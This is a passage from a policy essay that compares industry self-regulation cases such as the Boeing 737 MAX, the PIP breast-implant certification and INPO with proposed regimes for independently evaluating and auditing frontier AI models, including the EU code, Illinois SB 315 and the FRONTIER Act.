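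Some of the employees who acted for the FAA also reported pressure. A House of Representatives committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result "catastrophic". At least four employees with FAA duties knew about the test, but none told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

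Missing information only partly explains the FAA's response. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than most other countries did.

The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation can't be the whole cause of the failure. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than the FAA did. The arrangement failed because those engineers depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA had too few experts of its own to notice what they left out. An embedded AI evaluator at least has a different employer, but may depend on the developer just as much for information.

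### From German boilers to breast implants

Germany's TÜV inspection companies grew out of an industry-run scheme. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Boiler owners had good reason to want honest inspectors, since an explosion could kill their workers and destroy the factory. German states later accepted the associations' inspections in place of their own.

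A faulty breast implant is much harder to notice than an exploding boiler, and it harms the patient rather than the manufacturer. European law required companies selling implants to get a certificate from an approved private body, which they chose and paid. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use, and about 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

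TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. Its staff never examined the implants or PIP's business records, according to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less in laboratory tests. French health inspectors found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

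A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that it had followed the rules, which did not generally require surprise visits or product tests. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. The European Union has since required certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years.

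PIP's certifier was a large outside company with legal backing and a reputation to protect, but these advantages did not help while it mainly checked paperwork, on dates PIP knew in advance. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it read only the training records a developer had prepared for it.

### When confidentiality helps

INPO's confidential reports are the best argument that secrecy does not always make an industry less safe. INPO officials told GAO that utilities and their staff would be less candid if the public could read the reports. They also feared that a company facing public criticism would become defensive and do only what the law required.

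Suppose a plant has 100 faults. Its staff reveal 80 of them to a confidential team, but only 50 to a team that will publish its findings, and publicity forces the company to fix all 50. The confidential review is better if the company fixes more than 50 of the 80, or about 63%. A company watched by its insurer and regulator might fix 90% of the 80 (72 faults), while one with nothing to fear might fix 30% (24 faults).

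INPO had an interest in keeping its reports private, and GAO recorded its argument without testing it. But aviation has a similar system, in which NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns so the rest of the industry can avoid the same mistakes.

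Confidentiality does much more harm when it hides a danger from everyone who could act on it. Boeing's simulator result never reached the FAA, whereas INPO privately warned the other utilities, which could then check their own valves.

Confidential reviews can make nuclear plants safer, but the public can't use them to judge whether a plant is safe. Americans can make that judgment partly because the NRC publishes its own inspection findings. GAO therefore recommended that the NRC issue its public notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. AI companies may also need both confidential reviews and public findings. An engineer who is afraid to speak to METR might be frank with a visiting team that publishes nothing, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI. But the developer shouldn't count that team's visit as an independent evaluation, because outsiders couldn't learn what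 the team found.

### What the better schemes had

INPO and the early boiler associations seem to have done better than the other schemes, and they shared several conditions:

- Firms suffered from failures. A boiler owner could lose his factory, and a nuclear utility could lose its industry. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can try to repair a reputation without reducing pollution.
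- Inspectors looked at the equipment and how people ran it. Responsible Care relied on self-assessment, and TÜV Rheinland on documents and announced visits.
- Somebody could punish a firm that ignored the findings. The NRC could close a plant, and insurers could refuse cover. The FAA had as much power over Boeing, but it learned too little and then acted too late.
- Failure was easy to recognise. A boiler explodes, and a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Pollution is less visible, but a public register let King and Lenox measure it without the chemical industry's help.

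Five schemes are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary. INPO also had advantages that other industries would find hard to copy. King and Lenox note that it had relatively few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly could help another plant without losing customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing and security, and its website lists two initiatives: a safety research fund and information-sharing. It does not inspect or rate its members, and it cannot delay a release.

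The Frontier Model Forum's guidance leaves most decisions about outside evaluation to the developer. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how companies can use outside assessors "where appropriate". The Forum has also proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Some information would be public, some would go only to trusted experts, and the rest would stay private. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous details and resembles INPO's limited circulation of its reports, except that INPO's reports also went to an NRC inspector who was required to read them.

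In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

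The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would do more than the Forum. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors, according to Li Jia of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, who summarised The Information's report. The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and said that companies sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

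If the companies control SAFA, they would be accrediting their own auditors. The working group also discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though it was unclear whether anyone had asked her. If she took the role, METR could be assessing the companies while its head advised a body they had created. Her expertise might improve SAFA's standards, but METR would have to treat the role as a potential conflict of interest.

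AI lacks several of INPO's advantages. It has no counterpart to a reactor's unplanned shutdowns, which anyone can count and compare from year to year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The Forum is trying to agree on at least one measure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The scale gives scores from 0 to 3 for qualities such as how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and how easy it is to use.

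The draft compares each jailbreak with the other tools attackers have at the time, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but falling scores wouldn't show that a developer's safeguards had improved, because attackers' other tools might have improved instead.

AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. The closest equivalent to INPO's visits would be OpenAI's engineers inspecting Anthropic's training runs, and both companies would worry about their secrets. AI companies do share some interest in preventing accidents, since OpenAI's Hugging Face incident led to calls for regulation of the whole industry. But no law makes one developer help pay for another's accident, and a rival's failure may bring in customers. Some companies may also stay out of a joint scheme. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide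 coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Meta was not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments.

The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but it can't shut down a company's systems, and ETV Bharat reports doubts within the industry about its funding and expertise. FINRA is also a private body, but US law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Unless SAFA had similar legal backing, a developer it judged unsafe could leave and release its model anyway.

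## Laws and standards that would require independence

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can opt out of a voluntary scheme but not a law. By December 2026, a few laws dealt with outside scrutiny of frontier AI, though most did not require model testing.

### Testing a model and auditing a policy

Suppose a developer's safety policy promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons. An outsider could check any of these:

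- A model evaluation tests whether the model gives such help.
- A compliance audit establishes whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.
- An adequacy assessment judges whether the policy would keep the danger acceptably low, even if the developer followed it perfectly.

A developer with a dangerous model could pass a compliance audit, because a policy can promise a test without promising to act on the result, and a developer with a safe model could fail by skipping a step. Compliance audits are still useful. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own policy, and an auditor could check whether the company then did what the policy required.

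The table compares the main standards and laws. "Unclear" marks a point that published accounts don't settle.

| Instrument | Who must be evaluated | Who selects the evaluator | Access | Publication | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Nobody | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Whatever the developer grants | Evaluators can document the terms they worked under | No legal penalty |
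| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| EU Code of Practice (in use) | Signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer; the European Commission can also appoint experts | Adequate for the evaluation | A summary, where needed to address the risk | Fines, if the developer has broken the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers, for compliance | Developer | All reasonably necessary material | A summary within 30 days | Civil penalties |
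| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Nobody under SB 813 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (proposed) | Large developers, for compliance | Developer | All reasonably necessary material and staff | A summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | Very large developers, for adequacy | Developer, from a licensed list | The same, with any limits disclosed | The same | The same; dangerous models can face suspension |

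### AEF-1 and the White House Accord

AEF-1 sets terms for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum presents it as an example of how to standardise the conditions in its open letter. The Forum also links to three early users. Transluce used AEF-1 in an evaluation about mental health, METR used it in its May 2026 report on risks across the industry, and SecureBio used it in its working principles.

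AEF-1 can't force a developer to accept its terms, but it lets readers see how far an evaluation fell short of them, as with SecureBio's four days with Astra. It could also gain legal weight. Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI safety auditing has few of either, so a standard that evaluators widely adopt now could shape what the law later requires.

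The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much vaguer. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and doesn't define independence. OpenAI even counts Goodfire's largely internal work towards the accord. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but it would struggle to prove a breach of such loose terms.

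### The European code and its exceptions

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

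Under the safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must do their own tests and also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

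Both exceptions give the developer considerable room to avoid independent evaluation. Under one, the developer itself compares its model with the reference model, though it must justify its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The other could apply often while evaluators are scarce, and a developer might make them scarcer by offering poor terms.

The code does more for researchers after release. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days. This resembles the safe harbour that American researchers have sought since 2024. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. This power is for cases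 where the developer's documents are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating, so developers will still choose most evaluators.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed its Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. California and New York have similar laws on safety policies and incident reports, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

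Law firms have described the Illinois audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a test of the model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower statutory wording, which calls for an "independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditor will therefore largely compare the developer's conduct with the framework the developer wrote.

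The law partly protects the auditor's independence. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other beyond the fee, which can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Employees can report concerns anonymously through an internal channel and get monthly updates on what the company has done about them. Breaches can lead to civil penalties, but the law doesn't give private citizens a right to sue.

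### Passing the audit with a narrow policy

Suppose a developer wants a clean audit without much scrutiny of its models. In its policy, it promises to test for biology and hacking, but to use outside testers only where it thinks that appropriate. The policy covers little about deception. During the year, the developer gives a biology evaluator four days with the public version of its model and invites nobody else.

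The developer then talks to three audit firms and hires one for a fixed fee because that firm tends to treat missed deadlines as minor. The auditor sees every document it requests, finds records of the promised tests, and reports that the developer has "substantially complied", which is the Illinois law's standard as Latham & Watkins describes it. The developer publishes a short summary. Although nobody has lied in this process, no outsider has looked for deception.

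Illinois would let readers notice part of this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. But a reader who learns that only biologists took part can't make the developer invite anyone else. The ban on financial interests also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient firm that owns no shares in it.

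The gap in scope can be closed only if someone other than the developer decides what the policy must cover. The European code partly does this by naming four risks, although its exceptions can still let a developer go without an outside evaluator. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further by having an outsider judge the policy itself.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require a yearly compliance audit, much like Illinois's, from developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce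 Department, to assess whether their policies and practices are adequate.

An IVO could tell the developer in the example that its policy was inadequate because it ignored deception. The department would also set minimum requirements for every such policy. The IVO would have to consider models that the developer uses only internally. It would also have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't keep a bad report from the government. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

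The bill's definition of "adequate" is a weakness. A developer must reduce the danger enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the developer has done enough, even if it could remove most of the danger cheaply. The definition also relies on forecasts of a model's economic benefits, which experts in hacking or biology have no special ability to make and which the developer would probably supply.

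The bill reduces the danger of a lenient IVO but doesn't remove it. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The department could order further assessments to check an IVO's findings, but these would not be routine, unlike the re-checks in Gujarat. Developers would still choose from the licensed organisations, and the bill has no minimum term that would stop them from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

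An IVO that had warned of a fault and recommended an adequate remedy would keep its licence if the developer ignored the advice. This would encourage candour, but it might also lead IVOs to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. Courts could hold an IVO liable only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some immunity is reasonable, since a small nonprofit couldn't survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

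The bill also addresses selective testing and withheld results. When a developer releases a model, it would have to publish the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment carried out under its policy. It could not knowingly "convey a false impression" about them, even with accurate statements. That ban might have applied to METR's three figures for Sol if OpenAI had been required to report them and had published only the most favorable one. But prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew the impression was false, and the bill might not cover tests outside the policy. The developer could also redact trade secrets and security details if it described and justified each redaction. The government could review any redaction in an IVO's report that an official considered too broad.

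The bill hasn't become law, and its effect on state laws is in dispute. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting obligations. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the Illinois, California and New York laws. The bill could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

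The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump could veto a new version. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

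### California's voluntary version

California has adopted a voluntary framework for verification organisations through SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says a state agency will oversee requirements for these organisations' expertise and methods. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

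State approval would help a developer that wants a credible evaluator, but SB 813 wouldn't require developers to hire one. The meaning of approval would also depend on the standards. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer that had met only the minimum could advertise its model as verified, and customers might not know which standards it had met.

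Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The law could build a supply of qualified evaluators before anyone is required to use them, which would make a later requirement easier to meet.

### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary schemes can start sooner than legally required ones. Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators, and METR's team was inside the company by mid-October. Illinois's audits will begin about a year and a half after the law passed. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write its licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the licensing of the first suitable IVO to hire one, so the first reports might not arrive until 2029.

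The methods are also changing too fast to write into law. By June 2026, METR's software tasks were too short to measure Sol reliably, so a statute that had made them the official test would now require a measurement METR doesn't trust. There are also few people to do the work. Ten teams the size of METR's team at Anthropic would need 60 people, more than METR's entire full-time staff.

The main objection to voluntary arrangements is that a developer can end one when the findings turn bad. Defenders can reply that leaving would be embarrassing and would prompt questions from rivals, customers and journalists. This reply is good when a company has made a clear public promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September, but much weaker when a developer declines to renew a contract, because it doesn't have to give a reason.

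### The case for a legal duty

A legal duty stops developers from quitting audits this way. A developer in Illinois will need another audit in 2029 even if it disliked the one in 2028. The duty also covers companies that would never volunteer, and it keeps a careful developer from losing time to a rival that skips the checks.

Lawmakers can decide who must be evaluated, what the evaluator sees and what it may publish without prescribing any tests. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods but require it to keep them up to date. This approach is a response to opponents' worry that a legal duty would lock in poor tests and turn evaluation into paperwork.

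The shortage of evaluators is harder to address. Lawmakers can phase in the duty, as Illinois has done, or make an exception when nobody qualified is available, as the European code does. They may also be tempted to require compliance audits instead of model evaluations, because ordinary audit firms can supply more of the staff. Such a law would be easier to carry out, but the public would learn more about developers' paperwork than about their models.

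Industry groups object to having different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws generally, so it is little use for judging an audit requirement. Conflicting audits could still waste evaluators' time, and SB 315 includes provisions to fit with some other regulatory systems.

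### Licensed evaluators as a compromise

The middle proposal would make evaluation compulsory but leave the work to private organisations under government supervision. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses evaluators instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Private organisations can probably hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government department. Developers could start with existing evaluators, while the government kept the power to stop a dangerous model.

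Licensed evaluators may still compete to please the companies that choose them, as Gujarat's auditors did. Supporters can reply that, beyond licensing, the FRONTIER Act would give the government unredacted reports and the power to order further assessments. It would also require GAO to report to Congress every year on whether the IVOs remained independent of the industry.

That reply depends on whether the government has enough experts to use these powers. The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to reject the 737 MAX but lacked the expertise to question Boeing's work. The FRONTIER Act would charge developers the cost of running a public register but not the cost of supervising IVOs, which is a much larger job. A levy on developers could pay for that supervision, including random assignment and re-checks like those in Gujarat.
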